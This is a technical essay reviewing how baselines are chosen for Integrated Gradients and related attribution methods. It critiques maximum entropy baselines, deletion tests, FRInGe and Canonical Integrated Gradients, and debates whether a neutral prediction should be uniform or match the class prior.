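Deletion tests usually fill the deleted pixels with zeros, noise or a blur and record the drop in the logit or probability of the predicted class. Tan objects that this drop does not measure information consistently. An input with everything deleted should contain no more information than any other input, but he found many valid inputs with lower logits or probabilities than the usual replacement images by running 1,000 steps of gradient descent to lower those values for a class. He concludes that the replacement images still contain information.

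This experiment does not prove that the usual replacements contain information, though they may well. With ten classes, a neutral output gives "3" a probability of 0.1, but a model shown a clear 8 gives "3" a much lower probability. A search for the lowest probability of "3" therefore goes below 0.1 and ends at an input with strong evidence against "3".

Tan changes the test by replacing deleted pixels with values from the maximum entropy baseline and recording the entropy of the whole output instead of the score of one class. The test deletes pixels with positive attributions.

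The maximum entropy baseline guarantees only that deleting every pixel never reduces the model's uncertainty, since by definition no input has a higher entropy than the baseline. Tan presents this guarantee as the main advantage of his test, but the test deletes only some of the pixels, and the guarantee does not cover partly deleted inputs. In the two-pixel detector, for example, the baseline (0, 0.5) and the input (0.5, 1) both give a probability of 0.5 and an entropy of 1 bit. Replacing only the first pixel of the input with its baseline value produces (0, 1), which gives a probability of 1 and an entropy of 0, so by the test's own measure, deleting that pixel adds information.

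### The scores

Tan scored IG with eleven baselines on all 10,000 MNIST test digits. He also used 1,000 images from CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ResNet18, a deeper convolutional network. The table gives mean scores for some of the baselines, and higher scores are better.

| Baseline for IG | Fully connected, MNIST | CNN, MNIST | ResNet18, CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
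| Maximum entropy, unrestricted | 0.321 | 0.511 | 0.445 |
| Maximum entropy, one value | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.390 |
| Zero | 0.272 | 0.531 | 0.383 |
| White | 0.188 | 0.446 | 0.396 |
| Blurred input | 0.274 | 0.517 | 0.379 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.451 |
| Random attributions, for comparison | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.322 |

He concludes that the single-value version of his baseline equals or beats other single-value baselines, and that the unrestricted version equals or beats other baselines with varying pixels. The means support this in three of the six comparisons. Both versions won on the fully connected network. On the CNN, the single-value version won, but the blurred input beat the unrestricted version. On ResNet18, white beat the single-value version and Gaussian noise beat the unrestricted one.

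The paper also reports the variance of the scores, which helps to judge roughly whether the differences are meaningful. If we treat the scores as independent samples, the unrestricted baseline leads blur by about 12 standard errors on the fully connected network and trails a plain zero image by nearly 5 on the CNN. On ResNet18, it is effectively tied with Gaussian noise, with a gap of less than half a standard error.

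On ResNet18, random attributions reached over 70% of the unrestricted baseline's score, so most of the rise in uncertainty on that network comes from replacing any pixels at all rather than the right ones. On the fully connected network, random attributions scored almost zero.

Scores on the same test differ much more between attribution methods than between baselines. On the fully connected network, one form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, scored 1.283, while IG with the unrestricted baseline scored 0.319. Multiplying the gradient by the input scored 0.456 on that network and came first on the CNN with 0.598, ahead of IG with every baseline. If the test is reliable, IG is the wrong method for these networks, whatever its baseline. However, the order of the methods changed a lot between the two networks, so it may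 not hold on a third.

### Is the test circular?

The maximum entropy baseline has an advantage in this test because the test replaces deleted pixels with that baseline's values and uses entropy, the quantity the baseline maximises, as the score. With any other baseline, IG measures the effect of moving pixels to different values from those the test uses.

A linear model shows why the replacement values in a deletion test matter. Let F(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ and let the input be (1, 2). With a baseline of (0, 0), IG attributes 3 to the first feature and 4 to the second, so the second ranks higher. With a baseline of (0, 1), it attributes 3 to the first and 2 to the second, so the first ranks higher. If a deletion test replaces features with zeros, deleting the second feature lowers the output most, but if the replacements come from (0, 1), deleting the first lowers it most. In this example,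 each baseline therefore gives the better ranking on the test that uses its values.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result of this kind for linear models. When the test replaces features with zeros, the methods with the best possible score include IG, occlusion, and the gradient multiplied by the input. When the test adds uniform noise, the best methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Picard and colleagues also ranked more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images, using a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, and the ranking changed considerably depending on the replacement.

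Neural networks are not linear, so the advantage does not guarantee a win, and the unrestricted baseline won on only one of three networks. Because the test favours the baseline, the wins are weak evidence for it, and the loss on the CNN is stronger evidence against it. A fairer test would draw its replacements from several sources and also report a measure other than entropy. Tan acknowledges that deletion tests are still controversial, though his example is correlation between features rather than circularity.

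Picard and colleagues support Tan's criticism of the usual baselines. They argue that an image made entirely of baseline pixels should give nearly equal logits for every class, but they found that most common baselines lead to confident predictions. Like him, they conclude that the baseline should depend on the model but not on the image being explained. They look for an image that sets the features in the network's second-to-last layer to zero.

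### Measuring information as 1/H

To justify the new test, Tan treats the information in an input as proportional to 1/H, where H is the entropy of the model's output. 1/H rises as uncertainty falls, as a measure of information should. But such a measure should also be zero when there is no information, and 1/H never reaches zero. With ten classes and natural logarithms, H is at most ln 10 ≈ 2.303, so 1/H is at least 0.434. The minimum is 1.44 with two classes and 0.145 with 1,000. By this measure, a completely neutral output would contain ten times as much information in a two-class problem as in a 1,000-class problem.

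The KL divergence of the output from the uniform distribution, log K − H, does not have this problem, because it is 0 for a uniform output. The table compares the two measures for ten classes when one class has the probability shown and the other nine share the rest equally.

| Probability of the top class | H | 1/H | ln 10 − H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.434 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.792 | 0.558 | 0.511 |
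| 0.9 | 0.545 | 1.84 | 1.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.078 | 12.8 | 2.22 |
| 0.999 | 0.010 | 99.0 | 2.29 |

As the output approaches certainty, 1/H grows without limit. Raising the predicted probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 86 to 1/H but only 0.07 to ln 10 − H. If a test averaged changes in 1/H over many images, those with the most confident predictions would dominate the result.

Measuring information as 1/H or as log K − H gives the same baseline, because both measures fall as H rises and so reach their minimum at the same input. The choice probably does not affect the published scores either. Their averages lie between about 0 and 1.3, which fits a change in entropy, since changes in 1/H would be far larger for confidently classified digits. The flaw is in the argument that connects entropy to information, and replacing 1/H with log K − H fixes it.

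### Later work

No independent replication of these experiments seems to have appeared by October 2026, and recent comparisons of baselines tend to leave out the maximum entropy baseline. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) weights baselines by a measure of their suitability. Its candidates are black, white, the median colour, the average colour of the image's corners, and random pixels. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tests three baselines with ResNet18 on 500 ImageNet images. On a measure where higher is better, IG scored 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blur. It is unfortunate that the maximum entropy baseline was not included, since the choice of baseline affected the score so much.

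*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) rejects neutrality as a criterion and argues that the baseline should depend only on the input. Its example is object detection, where part of the output is the coordinates of a box around the object. These coordinates do not pass through a softmax function, so they have no entropy to maximise, and a black image does not produce neutral coordinates. The example shows that the maximum entropy baseline requires a model that outputs probabilities, but it does not show that neutrality is the wrong aim for a classifier.

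*FRInGe* uses the idea most directly. It keeps the uniform output as a target but no longer looks for a single baseline image. Instead, it starts from the input and plans a series of predictions that lead from the model's actual output to the uniform distribution. The square roots of the class probabilities mark a point on a sphere, because their squares add up to 1, and the planned path is the shortest arc between the points for these two distributions. For two classes, the halfway point between (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) is about (0.85, 0.15), whereas a straight line would give (0.75, 0.25).

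The program then changes the image step by step so that the model's output follows this path as closely as possible. It adds up the gradients of the logit being explained over these steps, as IG does. The final image is the baseline. Each input therefore has its own baseline, which lacks the independence that Tan wanted.

The path often ends before the output reaches the uniform distribution. On ResNet50, the average divergence from uniform at the end was 2.4, where the maximum is ln 1000 ≈ 6.9. A prediction with that divergence is about as uncertain as an even choice among 88 of the 1,000 classes. On ResNet18, the remaining divergence was only 0.15. These figures come from runs with no limit on how far the image could move in one step. *FRInGe* normally sets a limit to make the sum of gradients more accurate, but this tends to leave the output further from uniform.

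A large change in entropy may barely alter how the image looks. In one version without smoothing, the predictions became much more uncertain, but the image stayed close to the original, with changes that looked like fine speckle. *FRInGe* therefore adds a penalty for rough changes, which reflects a preference about images that does not come from the entropy criterion.

The method did well on a measure of whether the size of the attributions matches changes in the model's confidence. On ResNet18 it scored 0.597, compared with 0.443 for IG and 0.577 for Blur IG, and it had a higher mean than ten existing methods on five of six networks. It did worse than Blur IG in an ordinary deletion test, scoring 0.130 to Blur IG's 0.096, where lower is better. *FRInGe* suggests that Blur IG may benefit because the test also blurs the deleted pixels, which is another case of the circularity problem. The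 method took 5 to 22 times as long as IG with 300 steps.

These results do not show whether the uniform target caused the improvement, because the method also changes the path, the step sizes and the smoothness of the image, and the experiments that remove parts of the method all keep the same target. *FRInGe* describes the uniform distribution as one of several options. The same procedure could aim for an output that favours a chosen alternative class, or one that gives two classes equal probability.

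## Should a neutral prediction be uniform or match the class prior?

Tan's maximum entropy baseline and *FRInGe* both use the uniform distribution to represent a model with no information. But when some classes are much more common than others, a person with no information about a case would start from how common each class is. If 1% of people have a disease, a doctor who knows nothing about a patient should put the risk at 1%, not at the 50% a uniform distribution gives.

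### Two measures of the information in one input

Mutual information is an average over all possible inputs. To judge a single baseline x', we need a measure of how much one learns about the label Y from that input alone. One candidate is the reduction in entropy:

$$H(Y) - H(Y \mid x')$$

Here H(Y) is the entropy of the class prior and H(Y | x') is the entropy of the class probabilities given x'. The other candidate is the divergence of those probabilities from the prior:

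$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(y \mid x') \,\|\, p(y)\bigr)$$

For an artificial input such as a grey image, we have to use the model's output in place of the true class probabilities. The table gives both measures for the disease, in bits.

| Probability of disease given x' | Reduction in entropy | Divergence from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.92 | 2.33 |
| 99% | 0 | 6.50 |

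The prior has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because a doctor who assumes that a patient is healthy is almost always right. An output of 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, so the reduction in entropy is 0.08 − 1 = −0.92 bits. This is negative because the doctor has become less certain, even though she has learned something important. The divergence of the output from the prior is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) = 2.33 bits, and a divergence is never negative.

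The last row shows a more serious problem with the reduction in entropy. A doctor who is 99% sure that a patient is ill is as certain as one who is 99% sure that the patient is healthy, so the reduction is 0 even though the output is the reverse of the prior. The divergence is 0 only when the output equals the prior.

The reduction in entropy and the divergence from the class prior both average to the mutual information. Suppose 2% of people have a symptom that carries a 50% risk of a disease, and nobody else has the disease, so the overall rate is 1%. The average reduction in entropy is 0.02 × (−0.92) + 0.98 × 0.081, and the average divergence is 0.02 × 2.33 + 0.98 × 0.0145. Both come to 0.061 bits, even though for a patient with the symptom the reduction in entropy is −0.92 bits and the divergence is 2.33 bits.

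One advantage of the reduction in entropy is that it adds up over successive observations. If a patient with the symptom takes a test that settles the diagnosis, the symptom contributes −0.92 bits and the test contributes 1 bit. The total is 0.08 bits, the doctor's initial uncertainty. The corresponding divergences are 2.33 bits and 1 bit, but they add up only on average, because the final result diverges from the original prior by 6.64 bits if the patient is ill and 0.01 bits if not. Additivity is useful for following a diagnosis through several tests, but a baseline is a single input, so it matters more that the measure is 0 only at the prior, as the divergence is.

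### What the uniform distribution assumes

Maximising the entropy of the output minimises the reduction in entropy, but does not necessarily make it zero. For the disease, the maximum entropy baseline is an input for which the model predicts a 50% chance of disease, which would alarm a doctor.

The choice between a uniform prediction and the class prior can reverse the meaning of an explanation. Suppose a model gives a patient a 3% risk of a disease, when the average risk is 1%. If the baseline prediction is 50%, completeness makes the attributions sum to −0.47, so the explanation consists mostly of reasons why the patient is probably healthy. If the baseline prediction is 1%, the attributions sum to +0.02 and explain why the patient's risk is higher than average.

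With balanced classes the two criteria agree, because the divergence from a uniform prior equals the reduction in entropy for every output. Both are 0 only at the uniform distribution. The classes in Tan's image tests are equally or almost equally common, so his results are not evidence for choosing the uniform distribution over the prior.

*FRInGe* justifies its uniform target with the maximum entropy principle, which is to choose the most uncertain distribution consistent with what is known. This argument supports a uniform target only when the class frequencies are unknown, because the only distribution consistent with known frequencies is the class prior.

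The uniform distribution also depends on how the model's designers divided up the classes. If they split the disease into nine subtypes and keep "healthy" as a single class, the uniform distribution gives a 90% probability of disease, while the prior probability is still 1%.

The class prior also has a weakness, because it depends on the population. The same disease might affect 1% of people at a screening centre and 20% of patients at a specialist clinic, so a predicted risk of 10% is high at the centre and low at the clinic. Developers also sometimes train on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients to make a rare disease easier to learn. The prior in the training data is then 50%, and a model that has learned nothing else predicts 50% for every patient. Anyone who uses the prior therefore has to say which population it describes.

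### Regression has no uniform prediction

The maximum entropy criterion requires class probabilities, but a regression model outputs only a number, such as the price of a house. Adding a probability distribution around each predicted price doesn't help if the distribution is a bell curve with the same spread for every house, because the entropy is then the same for every house and all inputs tie for the maximum.

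The result also changes with the scale. If the model predicts the logarithm of the price with the same spread for every house on that scale, the distribution in dollars is wider for expensive houses, so the most expensive house has the highest entropy. Entropy for continuous quantities replaces a sum with an integral, and the encyclopedia article *Mutual information* warns that this step hides many subtleties and can fail for distributions that are not smooth enough.

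*Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026), a working paper on Hentschel's website, gives a definition that covers both cases. The neutral prediction is the best constant prediction, the one a person would make for every input without looking at any of them. The best constant is the one with the lowest loss, the measure of error that suits the task. Under squared error, it is the mean outcome.

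For a classifier, the usual loss is the log loss, the average surprisal of the correct class. If a model gives every case the same probabilities q, its expected log loss is

$$H(Y) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(y) \,\|\, q\bigr)$$

which is smallest when q equals the class prior. Giving every patient a 50% risk costs 1 bit per patient, while giving every patient a 1% risk costs 0.08 bits. This is the best argument for the prior, because it derives the neutral prediction from the task the model was trained on. It also makes the neutral prediction depend on the loss. Under absolute error, for example, the best constant is the median, which can be well below the mean for house prices.

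### Canonical Integrated Gradients

Many inputs usually produce the neutral prediction f₀, and together they form the neutral set, {x : f(x) = f₀}. In Hentschel's method, Canonical Integrated Gradients (CIG), the ideal reference is the data distribution restricted to this set rather than a single input, so that every baseline is both realistic and neutral.

CIG works with logits when it explains a classifier. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so Hentschel first subtracts the average logit from each one. The neutral prediction is the set of centred logits that corresponds to the class prior. For the disease, these are about −2.3 for "ill" and +2.3 for "healthy".

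Few observations, if any, produce exactly f₀, so the program gives every training example a weight that falls with the distance of its prediction from f₀. If rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − f₀ is the gap for example i, the preliminary weight is

$$q_i = \frac{\exp\bigl(-\tfrac{1}{2}(r_i/\tau)^2\bigr)}{\sum_j \exp\bigl(-\tfrac{1}{2}(r_j/\tau)^2\bigr)}$$

Statisticians call this a kernel weight. The bandwidth τ controls how quickly the weights fall as the gap grows. An example with a gap of τ gets 61% of the weight of an exactly neutral one, and an example with a gap of 3τ gets about 1%. Hentschel sets τ to a low quantile of the gaps, such as the 5th percentile.

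The weighted average of the predictions will usually miss f₀ slightly. A correction then finds the closest set of weights that hits f₀ exactly. If μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the gaps under the preliminary weights, the corrected weights are

$$w_i = q_i\left(1 - \frac{\mu\,(r_i - \mu)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

For example, if three observations have gaps of −1, 0 and 2, and τ = 1, the preliminary weights are 0.35, 0.57 and 0.08, and the weighted average gap is −0.19. The corrected weights are 0.26, 0.61 and 0.13, which bring the average to −0.26 + 2 × 0.13 = 0. The formula sometimes produces negative weights, and the program then solves the same problem with negative weights disallowed. No solution exists if every prediction in the data lies on the same side of f₀. Hentschel treats that as a sign of a badly calibrated model or a change in the data.

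The explanation is the weighted average of IG over these baselines:

$$\mathrm{CIG}(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{IG}(x, x_i)$$

where IG(x, xᵢ) is the attribution of input x from baseline xᵢ. By completeness, the scores sum to exactly f(x) − f₀. The weights depend on the model and the data but not on the input being explained, so all explanations share one reference.

The natural comparison is Expected Gradients, which averages IG over baselines drawn from the whole dataset:

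$$\mathrm{EG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\bigl[\mathrm{IG}(x, x')\bigr]$$

Here D is the distribution of the data. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced Expected Gradients and presents it as a version of IG with fewer settings to choose. Its scores sum to the output at x minus the average output over the data. For a regression model whose predictions are right on average, that average is f₀, so Expected Gradients and CIG explain the same total. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* criticises Expected Gradients for weighting all baselines equally for every input. CIG also weights baselines unequally, but according to their neutrality rather than their suitability for a particular input.

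### A regression with a known answer

Hentschel first tests a formula simple enough to solve by hand, f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of (x₁ − 1)² is 2 and the average of x₂ is 0, so the neutral prediction is 2. At the average input, (0, 0), the model predicts only 1, because squaring makes values far from 1 count for more. Attributions measured from a baseline at the average input therefore add up to the wrong total, however much data one collects.

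The model adds a function of x₁ to a function of x₂, so IG gives each feature its function's value at the input minus its value at the baseline. The table shows the attributions that follow from Hentschel's averages for the input (3, 0), where the model predicts 4.

| Reference | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average input | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Expected Gradients | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| CIG | 2.44 | −0.44 | 2 |

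Expected Gradients and CIG give the same total but divide it differently. CIG gives x₂ a negative score although its value is exactly average. Most data points lie close to (0, 0), where the prediction is below 2. Those with a prediction that reaches 2 have an average x₂ of 0.44, so the overall average is low by comparison.

Hentschel describes this as genuine structure in how the model departs from neutrality and calls the difference a bias in Expected Gradients, but it is a bias only if CIG is the right target. A user who wants a feature with an average value to get no credit in this model would prefer Expected Gradients. Neutrality is no reason to overrule them, since both references have an average prediction of 2.

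CIG's clearer practical advantage is that it needs fewer random baselines. Its attributions have a variance of 1.83 across baselines, compared with 7 for Expected Gradients, so Expected Gradients needs nearly four times as many baselines to reach the same precision.

### House prices

The second regression uses 2,930 house sales in Ames, Iowa. Hentschel trained a network on half of them to predict the logarithm of the price. The neutral prediction is the average of these logarithms, 12.014, or about $165,000. A house with average features gets a prediction of 11.948, about $154,500, while the 1,000 houses he used for Expected Gradients average 12.002.

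The choice of reference made little difference to which features mattered overall. CIG's average importance scores correlated at 0.996 with those from Expected Gradients and 0.995 with those from the average-features baseline. However, the most important feature changed for 17% to 20% of individual houses. CIG explained 1,000 houses in 1.5 seconds, compared with 18.7 seconds for Expected Gradients, because it needed only 123 baselines instead of 1,000.

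In a regression, however, even a neutral prediction is informative. The network explains about 79% of the variance in log prices on new houses, so about 21% remains once an observer has seen its prediction. If we assume normal distributions with the same spread for every house, the distribution of possible prices after an exactly average prediction diverges from the prior by 0.54 bits. The observer has learned that the price is probably close to average, so the house is unlikely to be a mansion or a ruin. CIG matches the mean of the prior but ignores its spread. A classifier avoids this problem because its output probabilities specify the whole distribution.

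### Are the neutral digits neutral?

Hentschel's only classification test uses 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. He trained a network on 1,257 of them and explained its predictions for the other 540, 98.1% of which were correct. For each reference, he averaged the size of every pixel's attribution over the test images and compared the results with CIG.

| Reference | Correlation with CIG over the 64 pixels | Images with the same top pixel as CIG |
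|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.754 | Not reported |
| Average image | 0.990 | 59% |
| Expected Gradients | 0.989 | 55% |

The black image gives clearly different explanations from the other references. The others agree closely on average, but they disagree about the most important pixel in over 40% of images. The test doesn't show which explanation is right, because it has no correct explanations to compare against and no deletion test. It also can't distinguish the class prior from the uniform distribution, because the ten digits are about equally common.

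CIG is supposed to use images that are uninformative to the model, but an accurate classifier has few of these. A neutral digit would get a probability of about 0.1 for its correct class, so its log loss would be ln 10 ≈ 2.3. The average log loss on the test images was 0.062, so even if all the other images had no loss, at most 0.062/2.3 = 2.7% of them could be neutral. If the network fits its training images at least as well, at most about 34 of the 1,257 are neutral.

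The weights are spread over far more than the 34 neutral images. Their effective sample size, 1/Σwᵢ², is about 341, so they are as spread out as equal weights on 341 images. With this spread, the 34 neutral images can hold at most about 29% of the total weight. The reference is therefore neutral only on average, because over two thirds of its weight is on images that are not neutral individually.

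The bandwidth rule helps to explain this. Because τ depends on the smallest gaps in the data, some images always count as close to neutral, even if the closest ones are far away. The correction then makes the average prediction exactly neutral by balancing confident predictions of different digits, such as a 3 and a 7. The result resembles Expected Gradients, which also averages over clear examples of every digit. Hentschel's variance figures fit this explanation. On the digits, the median variance for Expected Gradients was only 1.08 times that for CIG, compared with 3.83 times in the artificial regression.

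Completeness still holds, so the scores sum to the correct total. But the explanation compares the input with a balanced mixture of recognisable digits, not with images that leave the model undecided. The problem should grow as classifiers improve, because a perfect classifier would not be undecided about any image in the data. It is much less serious in regression, where, for example, many houses have an average predicted price.

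*A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) applies the same idea to Shapley values, using 100 equally weighted images of the same digits. Hentschel selects images with predictions near the neutral one, then adjusts the selection to bring its average prediction closer to neutral. The remaining gap, in standardised units, was 0.16, compared with 0.27 for 100 random images, 0.83 for the average image and 2.13 for a black image. He notes that images can each be close to neutral without their average being neutral. A set with a neutral average can also contain images that are far from neutral, and he does not report how far the individual images are.

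This companion paper also defines the neutral logits differently, by averaging the logits over the data. *Canonical Integrated Gradients* averages the probabilities and then converts the result into logits. Only the average of the probabilities matches the class prior. The difference is probably small with balanced digits, but it can be very large for a rare disease. Suppose a model gives 2% of people a risk of 50% and everyone else a risk of 0.01%. The average risk is 1%, but the average logit corresponds to a risk of about 0.012%. Confident cases dominate the average logit because logits grow without limit as a model becomes more certain.

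Expected Gradients has the same problem when it explains logits. Its scores sum to the input's logit minus the average logit, which serves as the reference. That average can correspond to a probability far from the class prior, even when the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

### A decision threshold as the neutral prediction

Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, define the neutral prediction by how people use the model, which in their paper is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network of fully connected layers. A value is neutral if a decision maker acts one way when the prediction is above it and another way when the prediction is below it. A prediction at exactly that value gives no reason to prefer either choice.

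If doctors order a biopsy when the risk of disease is above 5%, then 5% is the neutral prediction. For a patient with a predicted risk of 3%, the attributions sum to −0.02 and explain why the risk is too low for a biopsy. Relative to a class prior of 1%, the same patient's attributions sum to +0.02. Both explanations are correct, and a doctor could reasonably want either.

Izzo and colleagues then choose one input at the threshold, using a rule based on the quantiles of each feature. They tested this baseline with a threshold of 0.5 on 100 artificial datasets and on records of credit card customers, some of whom had defaulted. As they replaced features with baseline values, they tracked the absolute logit, |ln(p/(1 − p))|, where p is the predicted probability. This is the absolute difference in surprisal between the two outcomes. They treat a value of 0 as a sign that the model has become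 uninformative. Only their baseline brought the absolute logit steadily down to 0 on all the datasets.

The test's design partly guarantees this result. The absolute logit is 0 only at p = 0.5, and the baseline is an input chosen to give p = 0.5, so replacing every feature must bring the absolute logit to 0. With a threshold of 0.2, the same method would end at an absolute logit of 1.39, and its neutral baseline would register as informative on the test. The steady decline before the endpoint is better evidence, since the choice of endpoint does not guarantee it.

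They also used ROAR, a test that replaces the highest-ranked features with their averages, retrains the model and measures how much its performance falls. On the artificial data, averaging over baselines drawn from the dataset did best, followed by a baseline of zeros and the threshold baseline. On the credit card data, the threshold baseline did best. To make retraining practical, they cut the credit card data to a sample of about 300 customers with equal numbers in each class. The threshold, the class prior in that sample and the uniform prediction were therefore all 0.5, so the test couldn't show which of them is the best reference.

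Hentschel accepts that a threshold is the right reference for explaining a decision. He reserves "canonical" for the prior because, in his view, every other reference adds information. A threshold does add information, since it reflects the harms of missing a disease and of an unnecessary biopsy. But the prior also contains information about how common the disease is in a particular population, and Hentschel himself suggests using a narrower population for some questions. For example, one might explain a newborn girl's predicted adult height by comparing it with the average for girls.

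With more than two classes, a threshold no longer gives a single reference. Hentschel's companion paper explains why a model chose one digit over another by giving the most weight to images near the boundary between those two digits. The baselines that explain why an image is a 5 and not a 9 therefore differ from those that explain why it is a 5 and not a 4. The class prior gives one neutral prediction for all ten digits.

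## Why do many different inputs pass the same information test?

A neutral prediction, whether it is uniform, equal to the class prior or at a decision threshold, is a condition on the model's output. Many inputs usually meet the condition, and IG can give a different explanation from each of them. Take a two-class model with the logit

$$z = 2x_1 + x_2 - 1$$

and the input (1, 1), where z = 2. At z = 0 both classes have a probability of 0.5, so the entropy is at its maximum. The baselines (0.5, 0) and (0, 1) both give z = 0. The slopes of a linear model are constant, so the attribution of a feature to the logit is its weight times its change from the baseline. From (0.5, 0) the attributions are 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 1 × 1 = 1. From (0, 1) they are 2 and 0.

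The attributions in both explanations sum to 2, as completeness requires. Every point on the line x₂ = 1 − 2x₁ is neutral, and the baseline (t, 1 − 2t) gives attributions of (2 − 2t, 2t). If the features must lie between 0 and 1, t runs from 0 to 0.5, so the first feature gets between half and all of the credit. Without those limits, the attributions can be any two numbers that sum to 2.

In any linear model whose weights are all nonzero, neutrality fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the features. For any list of attributions aᵢ that sums to the logit, the baseline with x'ᵢ = xᵢ − aᵢ/wᵢ is neutral and produces exactly that list.

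### More pixels than classes

A uniform prediction over K classes requires K equal logits, which gives K − 1 equations. An MNIST digit classifier has 784 input pixels and nine equations, so its neutral inputs typically form a 775-dimensional surface. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph and the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the surface typically has 149,529 dimensions. Stricter conditions shrink the set without reducing it to one image. Picard and colleagues require every feature in the second-to-last layer to be zero, which for a ResNet50 means 2,048 equations in 150,528 unknowns.

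Some changes to an image have no effect anywhere in the network. Suppose the first layer is fully connected and has 100 units for 784 pixels. Each unit responds to one weighted sum of the pixels, so there are at least 684 independent ways to change the pixels that leave all 100 sums unchanged. Two images that differ only in these ways can look different, yet every neuron has the same activation for both.

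IG still gives different attributions from two such baselines. The slopes along the two paths are identical, but the factor (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) differs. The baselines in the linear example are of this kind, because moving from (0.5, 0) to (0, 1) lowers 2x₁ by 1 and raises x₂ by 1. Studying the model's responses more closely cannot show which baseline to use, so the choice needs another criterion.

### Recognisable images with neutral scores

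A small change can make a classifier neutral about a recognisable photograph, just as it can bring the "elephant" score of a photograph of a microscope to zero. Suppose a linear classifier takes 150,528 colour values as input and its weights have an average size of 0.01. Lowering each value by one brightness level, 1/255, where its weight is positive, and raising it by one level where its weight is negative, reduces the logit by 150,528 × 0.01/255 ≈ 5.9. A photograph with a logit of 5.9 for "dog", which is a probability of 99.7%, would then score 50%, though nobody could see the difference.

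Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. Deep networks are also vulnerable to such inputs, and *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (Choi, Duplessis and Belongie, 2024) links this vulnerability to approximately piecewise linear decision boundaries. The unsmoothed version of *FRInGe* had the same problem.

The altered dog photograph is a poor baseline despite its perfect entropy. It differs from the input by one level at every pixel, so each colour value gets an attribution of |wᵢ|/255. These attributions depend only on the sizes of the weights, so they would be the same for any other photograph altered in the same way.

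*Best of both worlds* similarly reports that, for a given image, it was possible to find a visually identical one whose hidden-layer activations indicated the opposite of a concept, while the model's prediction stayed the same. An image's appearance and the model's output are therefore not enough to determine the activations in the hidden layers.

### Where gradient ascent stops

The arg max in Tan's formula is a set of inputs, and a program returns one of them. In the linear example, the gradient of the entropy with respect to the features points along the weights, (2, 1), or directly against them. A search that starts from (0, 0) follows this line to z = 0 and stops at (0.4, 0.2). One that starts from (1, 1) stops at (0.2, 0.6). The first baseline gives attributions of (1.2, 0.8), and the second gives (1.6, 0.4).

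The search stops at the first neutral point it reaches, having removed only what affected the output and left the rest of the starting image in place. A search that starts from a photograph of a dog can therefore end at an image that still shows the dog. In a deep network the uphill direction changes from step to step, so the step size and the stopping rule also affect where the search ends. Tan is right that one run per model takes little compute, but a second run from a different starting image would probably give a different baseline and therefore different explanations.

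### Rules for choosing one neutral input

To get a single baseline, a user has to add a rule, and each rule involves an assumption. The table applies some simple rules to the linear example, assuming that the average of the data is (0.5, 0.5), where z is 0.5.

| Rule | Baseline | Attributions at (1, 1) | Depends on the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral point nearest to the input | (0.2, 0.6) | (1.6, 0.4) | Yes |
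| Neutral point nearest to the data average | (0.3, 0.4) | (1.4, 0.6) | No |
| One value for all features | (0.33, 0.33) | (1.33, 0.67) | No |
| Gradient ascent from zeros | (0.4, 0.2) | (1.2, 0.8) | No |

Nearness to the input is the rule behind the entropy-maximising baseline in *Best of both worlds*, which applies it to activations. It assumes that the best picture of absence is the smallest change that makes the model undecided. In a linear model with weights w, the nearest neutral point gives feature i an attribution of

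$$z(x)\,\frac{w_i^2}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

so the first feature gets 80% of the total for every input. At (1, 0) the second feature still gets its 20%, although its value is 0. The rule also brings back nearly all the information about the input, since the baseline differs from it in only one direction.

Choosing the neutral input nearest the data average gives every input the same baseline and keeps that baseline away from extreme values. But the average of many photographs is a blur that resembles none of them, so this rule does not guarantee a realistic image. Requiring a single value for all features rules out shapes in the baseline. This suits images, whose pixels share a scale, but makes little sense for a table that contains both ages and incomes. Hentschel's method averages over the neutral set instead of picking one input, but it requires choosing the weights.

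### A baseline learned from interactions

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, use simplicity as the criterion. (An earlier version of the paper had "Masked States" in its title.) They measure the joint effect of a group of features S with the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory:

$$U_S = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |L|}\, v(L)$$

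v(L) is the output when the features in L keep their values and the others take their baseline values. For two features, the dividend is the output with both present, minus the outputs with each one alone, plus the output with neither. This isolates what the pair contributes together. In their view, the best baseline explains the model with the fewest groups of features that have a sizeable effect.

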